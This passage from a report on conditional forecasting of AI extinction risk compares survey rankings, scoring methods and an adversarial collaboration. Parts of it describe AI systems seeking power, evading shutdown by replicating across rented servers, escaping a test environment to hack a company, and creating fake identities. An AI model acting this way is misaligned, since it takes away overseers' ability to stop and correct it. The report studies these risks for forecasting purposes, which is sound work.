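| | Shutdown of a power-seeking AI | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Administrative disempowerment and "no aligned AGI" rank in the experts' top two by every method. Only the shutdown of a power-seeking AI always ranks in the superforecasters' top two, though administrative disempowerment and pathogens stay in their top three of eight. Deep learning revenue's ranking is the least well supported.

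Resampling is less reassuring than it sounds. If each simulated survey drew eight raters at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, about a third of the surveys would leave out the person responsible for the 25%. For mass deaths, which had seven raters, about a third would also leave out the one rater with a strong opinion. That node won 67% of its comparisons, roughly what one would expect if it won when that rater was included and lost otherwise.

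All three methods also reuse the same few answers, so they can't show what different people would have said, or what the same people would have said on another day.

### The same people two months later

The quick filtering round gives some evidence on that last point, because the superforecasters rated nearly all the interview questions then, two months before the main survey.

| Node | Quick score | Careful score |
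|---|---:|---:|
| **2030** | | |
| Extinction-level pathogens | 7.84% | 1.37% |
| AI in nuclear weapons control | 1.66% | 0.68% |
| Deception | 1.32% | 0.98% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 0.26% | 3.55% |
| AI arms race | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| AI that buys things | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| Deep learning revenue | 0% | 1.68% |
| **Later** | | |
| Mass deaths, weak response | 6.82% | 6.34% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI | 1.71% | 1.59% |
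| No aligned AGI | 0.71% | 0.37% |
| AI executives or research productivity | 0.56% | 0.26% |
| High investment, hard alignment | 0.38% | 0.54% |
| Failing institutions | 0.004% | 0.26% |

For the 2030 questions, individuals' quick scores barely correlated with their careful ones (0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31). Two people had correlations above 0.8, while five had correlations near zero or slightly negative. The question on deep learning revenue got a quick score of zero from every rater but ranked second on the careful scores.

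The person behind the 25% was one of those who changed their minds. In the quick round they scored administrative disempowerment at only 1.8%, and the question's wording didn't change between rounds. Their score for the pathogen question fell from 43% in the quick round to 1.2% in the careful one, though the question writers had rewritten its criteria, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, this person found a different 2030 question highly informative in each round, which weakens the argument that the outlier represents a faction.

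The correlation for the later questions was much higher, at 0.99, and five of the eight raters had individual correlations of 0.9 or more. But a single extreme answer can produce a similar correlation. Suppose seven people rate six questions twice, giving 42 pairs of scores. In 41 pairs, the scores average 0.7%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the first-round scores are unrelated to the second-round scores. If the last pair comes from one person who scores a question at 40% both times, the correlation across all 42 pairs is 0.97.

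A single outlier accounted for the high score of the mass deaths question in both rounds. Outside the top two questions, the correlations between the rounds were only 0.1 to 0.4. The repeat test therefore supports the top two places among the later questions but gives little support for the order below them. Individual raters' correlations were high, probably because most raters stuck with their own favourite later question.

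For events dated after 2030, the raters' forecasts of extinction if the event happened were also more stable (0.92) than their estimates of the event's probability (0.5). For 2030 events, both were unstable, at 0.2 and 0.37 respectively. After a longer look, the raters' median probability for the events rose from 12% to 23% for 2030 and from 10% to 25% for later dates.

This wasn't a clean test of reliability, because a person who changes an answer after 20 minutes of thought may have improved it, and two months of AI news in 2023 could have changed some minds. A fair test would repeat the careful survey with identical wording.

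The experts rated the questions only once. For 2030, the rankings by FRI's five stand-ins had a strong negative correlation with the experts' scores, so the questions the stand-ins preferred tended to do worse. For later dates, the correlations were moderate and positive, at 0.4 to 0.5. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the 2030 questions they left out of the experts' ranking might have scored better with these experts than the ones they kept.

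### Four events in one tree

Seven superforecasters worked on their group's combined tree in early 2024, and it has its own problems with averaging. Its four nodes are administrative disempowerment, extinction-level pathogens, mass deaths with a weak response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. FRI had planned to include the top node from each period by average and by standardized score. That rule would have included high investment with hard alignment, but FRI chose the shutdown node because the evidence for it was stronger overall.

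Each forecaster's probabilities for the 16 scenarios had to add up to 100%. A spreadsheet then showed them the overall extinction forecast their answers implied, so they could see whether it matched what they believed.

It seems odd that all four events together would raise the group's forecast only 10.7-fold, to about 10%, when the main results give a relative risk of 23 for mass deaths alone. The two figures are different kinds of average. For the 23, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each person's relative risk and then averaged the results. For the tree, they averaged the forecasts first and then divided. Take two invented skeptics:

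| | Starting forecast | Forecast after the event | Relative risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skeptic A | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Skeptic B | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Average | 0.55% | 6% | 51 |

The average of the two relative risks is 51, but dividing the average updated forecast (6%) by the average starting forecast (0.55%) gives only 10.9. Tiny starting forecasts have the most room to multiply, so the people who hold them have the most influence on the average of the ratios. The ratio of the averages depends more on people with larger forecasts.

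A higher starting forecast can also lower an event's relative risk. Between the two surveys, one forecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from about 1% to 4.2%. If a forecaster would move to 10% after a disaster, the relative risk is 100 when they start at 0.1%, but only 25 when they start at 0.4%.

Those two increases don't fully explain how the baseline got from 0.25% to 0.94%. The original eight forecasts add up to about 2%, and the increases add 3.5 percentage points. Even if the person who dropped out had forecast zero, the remaining seven would average about 0.8%. The rest presumably comes from how FRI combined the answers, averaging the scenarios' probabilities separately from the forecasts of extinction within them. Suppose one person gives a scenario a 0.1% chance and extinction a 50% chance if it happens, and another says 10% and 1%. The scenario adds 0.05 percentage points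 to the first person's forecast of extinction and 0.1 to the second's. But the averages are 5.05% and 25.5%, which multiply to 1.3%, far more than either person believes.

The forecaster at 4.2% also accounts for about three-quarters of the seven people's combined forecast, so the tree's baseline largely reflects one person's view. The top score for 2030 did too, though that may have been a different person.

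### Whether people can make these forecasts at all

A stable rating can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people are accurate at conditional forecasting, and that there is little research on how best to ask for such forecasts.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one branch happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates the part of a conditional forecast that can be checked by observation from the "counterfactual" part that can't. Climate scientists, for example, forecast temperatures for several levels of air pollution, but the world will follow only one path. The superforecasters' highest scores went to events they thought unlikely. If they are right, those events probably won't happen, and nobody will be able to check their most important forecasts.

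The same paper also treats conditional forecasts as a remedy for the problem that a forecast can change the outcome. If a public warning of disaster leads people to prevent it, the warning turns out to be wrong. A forecast that specifies what people do can avoid this problem.

Checks of conditional forecasts have found mixed accuracy. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reviews predictions of what would follow each possible result of the 2020 US presidential election. The forecasts for economic output and the stock market were good, but the forecast for the share of people in work was four percentage points too low.

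Experiments offer a better test, because researchers observe what happens both with and without the treatment. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, compared forecasts with results across 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but the average forecast still predicted the real effect quite well. If forecasts about AI are biased in the same way, the relative risks may be too large while their order is roughly right. This is only an analogy, because an experiment measures what a treatment causes, while a node's relative risk also includes what forecasters would learn from the event.

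DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field didn't improve accuracy, and that people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists did far better. Because this study compared professionals with the general public, both findings could be true if training in research helps a lot and specializing in the subject adds little. Neither study gives much reason to prefer either the experts' rankings or those of practised superforecasters.

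FRI has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the outcome is known within hours instead of decades. Such an experiment can show whether the method identifies informative events, but not whether people can apply it to something that has never happened.

The long horizon is a separate problem. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found little to learn from past exercises, mostly because the forecasts were too vague to judge or lacked probabilities. FRI's nodes avoid both faults. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data, from forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at everything. McCaslin and colleagues add that on some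 questions the experts beat simple extrapolation even at 25 years, though they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less.

Those questions were about things that change slowly, which the researchers chose to give forecasters a fair chance of being right. Slow change also helps the simple statistical models that *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) found to be reasonably well calibrated for economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. Such models need a long record of past data, and AI's record is short. Forecasters have also misjudged AI badly before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* showed this in 2025 when it checked the 2022 tournament.

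| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

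Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. But both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

This error affects the rankings of some nodes more than others. The superforecasters gave several capability milestones relative risks close to 1, so those milestones would score low however likely they were. Scores for misbehaviour and harm depend more on the probability of the event. A superforecaster who underestimated how soon AI systems would be able to deceive or seek power may also have misjudged how much such an event would change their forecast.

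The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so that accuracy is no basis for choosing between the two groups.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that conditional forecasts can show how informed people think the world works, even where forecasts can't converge on good answers, as with very distant outcomes. On this more modest defense of the method, the scores describe beliefs and needn't be accurate predictions. A description of someone's beliefs should still stay much the same from May to July unless something has changed their mind, so the near-zero correlation for the 2030 questions is a more serious problem than any doubt about 2100.

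FRI can now study this with far more people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same forecasters repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported the panel's first repeat of an earlier question. Repeating the node ratings in the same way would show which ratings stay stable.

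### The public versions

Few people have forecast the four nodes that FRI posted on Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives the latest available forecasts for each event, and Manifold's probability of extinction, as of May 2026, if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event | Metaculus | Manifold | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 7.9% (January 2025) | 34% (December 2025) | 34% | 8% |
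| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | – | – | 13% | 5% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 70% (October 2024) | 66% (May 2025) | 45% | 13% |
| Weak response, if AI kills over a million people by 2050 | 80% (October 2025) | – | 66% | 4% |

Metaculus displayed a range of 3% to 23% around its forecast for administrative disempowerment. Manifold's price for the same event was 34% in both March and December 2025, with the same trading volume, so apparently nobody had traded in those nine months and the December price reflected old opinions more than a current forecast.

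Manifold's conditional figures rank the events in much the same order of importance as the study did, with deep learning revenue mattering least in absolute terms. But the figures are inconsistent with each other. Those for administrative disempowerment, combined with its 34% probability, imply an overall extinction risk of about 17%, half of what the shutdown figures imply. Unlike the survey, a market has no consistency check, and too few people have traded to correct the prices.

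## What other exercises found most informative

The best comparison for the conditional trees study is an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it in April and May 2023, shortly before the main trees survey. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, and asked each of them for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed paper on the project, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

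The two sides hardly converged, even though they worked hard and could summarise each other's arguments well. Over eight weeks, the median concerned participant's forecast went from 25% to 20% and the median skeptic's from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

### How participants found and rated questions

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", the project's name for events that would change their forecasts. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI also considered events from the trees interviews. Participants spent up to ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising questions. They then spent about an hour on each of four questions and wrote down their reasons.

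Rosenberg and colleagues used the same informativeness score as the trees study but reported each group's median instead of its average, so one person's very high score couldn't put a question at the top. The table shows some of the main results. All the events have a 2030 deadline except the one on economic growth.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: score | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: score |
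|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 8.93% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.00% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
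| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that sought power | 30% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.04% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two events | 5% | 0.22% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0.00% | 20% | 0.45% |

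For both groups, the most informative 2030 question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. One skeptic explained that these researchers seem to think very differently from him and don't convince him now. Such questions show whose judgement each side trusts, but they are little help in knowing what to watch for, because they don't specify what would have changed the researchers' minds.

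Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups' top questions otherwise have nothing in common, but that depends partly on the ranking measure. They ranked questions by raw value of information, which puts the METR question eighth for the skeptics. It comes second when value of information is expressed as a percentage of the most each person could learn. The percentage is fairer because the skeptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and by that measure both groups found the METR question fairly informative.

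People in the same group also valued different events. The median concerned participant's own best question scored 5.29%, and the median skeptic's scored 9.53%. No 2030 question scored nearly as high for a group as a whole.

The collaboration also included several questions about policy, which the experts in the trees study hardly rated. The question of whether the United States requires testing of AI systems before release scored zero for the median participant on both sides. An enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months would lower the median forecast among concerned participants to 9%, but the question scored only 0.27% because they gave such a pause a 5% chance.

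The concerned participants' behaviour suggests that these policy scores may be too low. Six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three cited the growing response to AI risk among policymakers and the public as a reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now looked more likely. Yet the group had often predicted that particular policies would barely change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among the signs that people may not update as they say they will.

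### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer to agreement, so FRI also calculated each question's value of discrimination. This is how much two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. A negative value means they expect to disagree more.

In the ideal case, two people disagree about extinction only because they disagree about whether an event will happen. Suppose one puts extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Learning whether that growth happened would end nearly all of their disagreement.

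Real pairs were very different. The table shows how two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, rated the METR question. Theirs was the median of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, ranked by the percentage of each pair's disagreement that the answer was expected to remove.

| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
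| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |

To weight the two possible gaps, FRI combined the chances that Blake and Yael gave the finding. It took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then:

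$$0.222\times 30.3+0.778\times 19.2\approx 21.7$$

So Blake and Yael can expect the answer to bring them about one percentage point closer. The published measure uses log scores instead of percentage points. It counts what each person would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For two forecasts $a$ and $b$, the disagreement is:

$$D=\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)+\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,a)$$

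By this measure, Blake and Yael's disagreement falls from 1.135 to an expected 1.074, a reduction of about 5%, which is consistent with the published 5.35%.

The METR question produced one of the best results in the project. In its quick or in-depth version, it reduced disagreement the most of any 2030 question for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question ranked first for only seven. But even the best question left about 95% of the median pair's disagreement unresolved.

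Other questions would increase disagreement between the groups. The one about alignment researchers would increase it the most, by about 10% for the median pair. The concerned member's forecast would rise from 30% to 33.8% in the likely event that the researchers don't become more optimistic, while the skeptic's would stay near zero either way.

Participants also disagreed about explosive economic growth, even with others on their own side. Across both groups, ten thought it would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four saw no connection. Some thought that AI productive enough to cause such growth would be dangerous, while others thought the growth would mean that people had learned to control AI.

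### The METR question

The question resolves as yes if, by the end of 2030, METR (called ARC Evals in 2023) or a project with similar aims concludes that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild".

If evaluators reported this, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1%. Skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments for the danger, and this would be a demonstration. But they gave it only a 1% chance, and it would widen the gap between Blake and Yael from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the opposite result, in which models improve for years without these abilities appearing and the concerned group worries somewhat less.

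Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some of the concerned group would take it as a sign that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030. One skeptic said that the abilities might be very weak, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

No evaluator appears to have reported all three abilities by late 2026, though there is evidence for parts of them. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment that summer hacked another company, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded models trying to create fake online identities. But METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of what the models couldn't yet do. This suggests METR wasn't ready to give a positive answer.

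Avoiding shutdown in the wild may be the hardest condition to judge. A model might do it by renting servers from several companies, so that other copies keep running when one is stopped. A stricter evaluator might require the model to break into secure data centres and stay hidden there, which is far more difficult.

None of the questions rated carefully in the trees study was comparable to the METR question, and the skeptics found most of the study's capability questions nearly uninformative. The METR result suggests that skeptics can find a capability question informative if the capability would make AI hard to stop.

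### Escalating warning shots

The "escalating warning shots" question is whether AI will kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour's thought, the median concerned participant would forecast a 17% chance of catastrophe if this happened and 23.4% if it didn't. FRI later cited this result when a reader asked why experts expected so little protection from warning shots.

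The quick version of the same question gave the opposite result. After ten minutes or less, concerned experts' median forecast was 37% if the events happened and 23.3% if they didn't. In the hour-long version, they may have had time to consider how governments would respond to the deaths. But their in-depth forecasts if the events happened ranged from 6% to 90%, so a few changed answers could have moved the median a long way. The in-depth result is therefore weak evidence that concerned experts expect deadly accidents to make the world safer.

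The skeptics would have raised their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, one of their largest increases for any question. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" because they would be very worrying, however unlikely they are. This one scored only 0.01% because the median skeptic gave it a 0.25% chance of happening.

### Comparison with the trees study

Both studies found that concerned experts would learn most from questions about alignment and questions with later deadlines. In both, skeptics would learn more than the concerned group from questions about technology that could kill everyone. The trees study's question on extinction-level pathogens scored 1.37% with skeptics and 0.18% with experts. The collaboration's broader question on lethal technology scored 0.45% with skeptics and zero with the concerned group.

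Participants' forecasts for different kinds of extinction by 2100 help to explain this.

| How AI leads to extinction | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The skeptics thought human misuse was the most likely of the three, while the concerned group thought it was by far the least likely. A cheap, deadly technology matters most to people who worry mainly about misuse.

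The studies seem to conflict over large-scale harm. In the trees study, the skeptics' top question was whether AI would kill a million people and the response would be weak. It scored 6.34%, while escalating warning shots scored only 0.01% among skeptics in the collaboration. Part of the reason is that the trees question has a deadline 20 years later and specifies that the response fails. The rest is probably due to the scoring, because one person's strong opinion raised the trees average. A median would have removed most of that effect.

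The shutdown of a power-seeking AI scored well with both groups in the trees study. In the collaboration it scored only 0.04% with skeptics and 0.38% with the concerned group. The collaboration again used a deadline of 2030 instead of 2050, and its skeptics gave the event a 5% chance instead of 38%.

All eight superforecasters and many of the concerned experts took part in both studies, and some of the questions came from the same interviews, so agreement between the studies isn't independent confirmation. Skeptics found questions about lethal technology informative in both, but this mainly shows that the same people gave similar answers within a few months, and other skeptics might disagree.

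The final outcomes also differ. The trees study counted only events that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In the collaboration, an existential catastrophe could also be a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Wars and other disasters with survivors could therefore be more informative under the collaboration's definition. But few of the disasters people have in mind would cause a collapse that lasts a million years, so the wider definition probably affects the comparison less than the deadlines and the scoring do.

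Much of the disagreement that remained after the 2030 questions was about timing, and questions about 2030 could do little to settle it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance in total and the skeptics 30%. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 35% chance, while the skeptics gave only 7.6% and spread the rest over the following centuries.

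### Sensitivity analyses of Carlsmith's argument

Another way to find important uncertainties is to see which parts of an argument its conclusion depends on. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) estimated about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. It mainly argues that averages are misleading when people's estimates for each step differ by orders of magnitude. In a simplified example, a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%.

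| Number of steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, but there is an even chance that the true risk is below 1%. Nearly three-quarters of the average risk comes from the top row. Finding out whether the world was in that row would remove about 43% of a person's uncertainty about a catastrophe, far more than either group's average for any question in the trees study.

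A person who can't tell which row they are in should still use the average and put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5%. A low figure for a typical row can't replace that probability, so Froolow's 1.6% shouldn't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, a later version of the essay, focuses on this kind of doubt about a model's numbers. Such an analysis can show that the result depends heavily on whether alignment is hard, but it can't show what anyone would observe by 2030 if it were, so forecasters still need questions like those in FRI's studies.

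### Newer methods and language models

A single list of questions may not suit people who think about AI in different ways. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests that experts build their own trees and then forecast on each other's. Someone with a general idea of how competent institutions are might see two questions about governments as almost the same, while someone else might consider both essential.

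The proposed scoring also treats inconsistent forecasts differently from FRI's survey, which asked people to correct them. If thinking about an event moves someone's forecast from 10% to 13%, Molly counts the change as a sign that the event is informative. This can reward the wrong questions, because if the person ends up at 13% whether or not the event happens, finding out the answer wouldn't change their forecast any further.

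In a very small test at a forecasting conference in 2023, half the people in a room wrote questions about topics such as same-sex marriage in 2050, and the other half rated them by making forecasts. On average, the raters judged questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those written by people, without knowing which were which.

A larger test, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), used real changes in belief. It gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, a model received recent news and wrote a smaller question that should be answered within a 30-day window. The score was how much the market's forecast changed from the day before the answer to the day after, measured with the same divergence as in FRI's studies. Ezra Karger, who worked on FRI's adversarial collaboration, is a co-author.

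The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits (a unit of information). Picking a moment in the window at random scored 0.007, and picking the largest market movement with hindsight scored 0.129. More capable models generally wrote better questions, and stronger models have come out since the test. Other models' forecasts also became more accurate when they learned the answers to Claude's questions.

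Small differences in wording greatly affected how informative a question was. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, two models wrote similar questions to help predict whether any would be returned. The first was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they made two arrests. The second also required charges, which came four days later, after the market had reacted, so it scored only 0.002 bits. FRI's question writers faced the same problem when they turned experts' ideas into exact criteria.

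The method wouldn't work as well for extinction. It needs an active market whose prices respond to news within a day, and the public versions of FRI's questions have too few traders for that. Even in an active market, other news can move the price on the same day. FRI's studies avoid these problems by asking people how they would update, but the results then depend on people knowing this in advance.

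Language models are poor at a similar task, predicting which factual questions their own forecasts will disagree about. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models for these predictions, then had them forecast the same event many times and compared the reasoning. The tests covered 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events. For one game, a model expected its forecasts to disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but they differed over facts such as how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. The predictions matched the real differences less often than a random shuffle would have. Reading a single forecast helped but missed many of the differences.

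FRI was looking for future events, but many of these differences were about facts that someone could look up. People may also be better judges of their own thinking than these models are. But the trees interviews relied on experts to name, within an hour, the events that would change their forecasts, and nobody has checked whether they named the right ones. Reber and colleagues' results suggest another approach, in which several experts write out their full reasoning and researchers look for the points where it differs. The adversarial collaboration came closer to this than the interviews did, because its calls began with two people who already disagreed.
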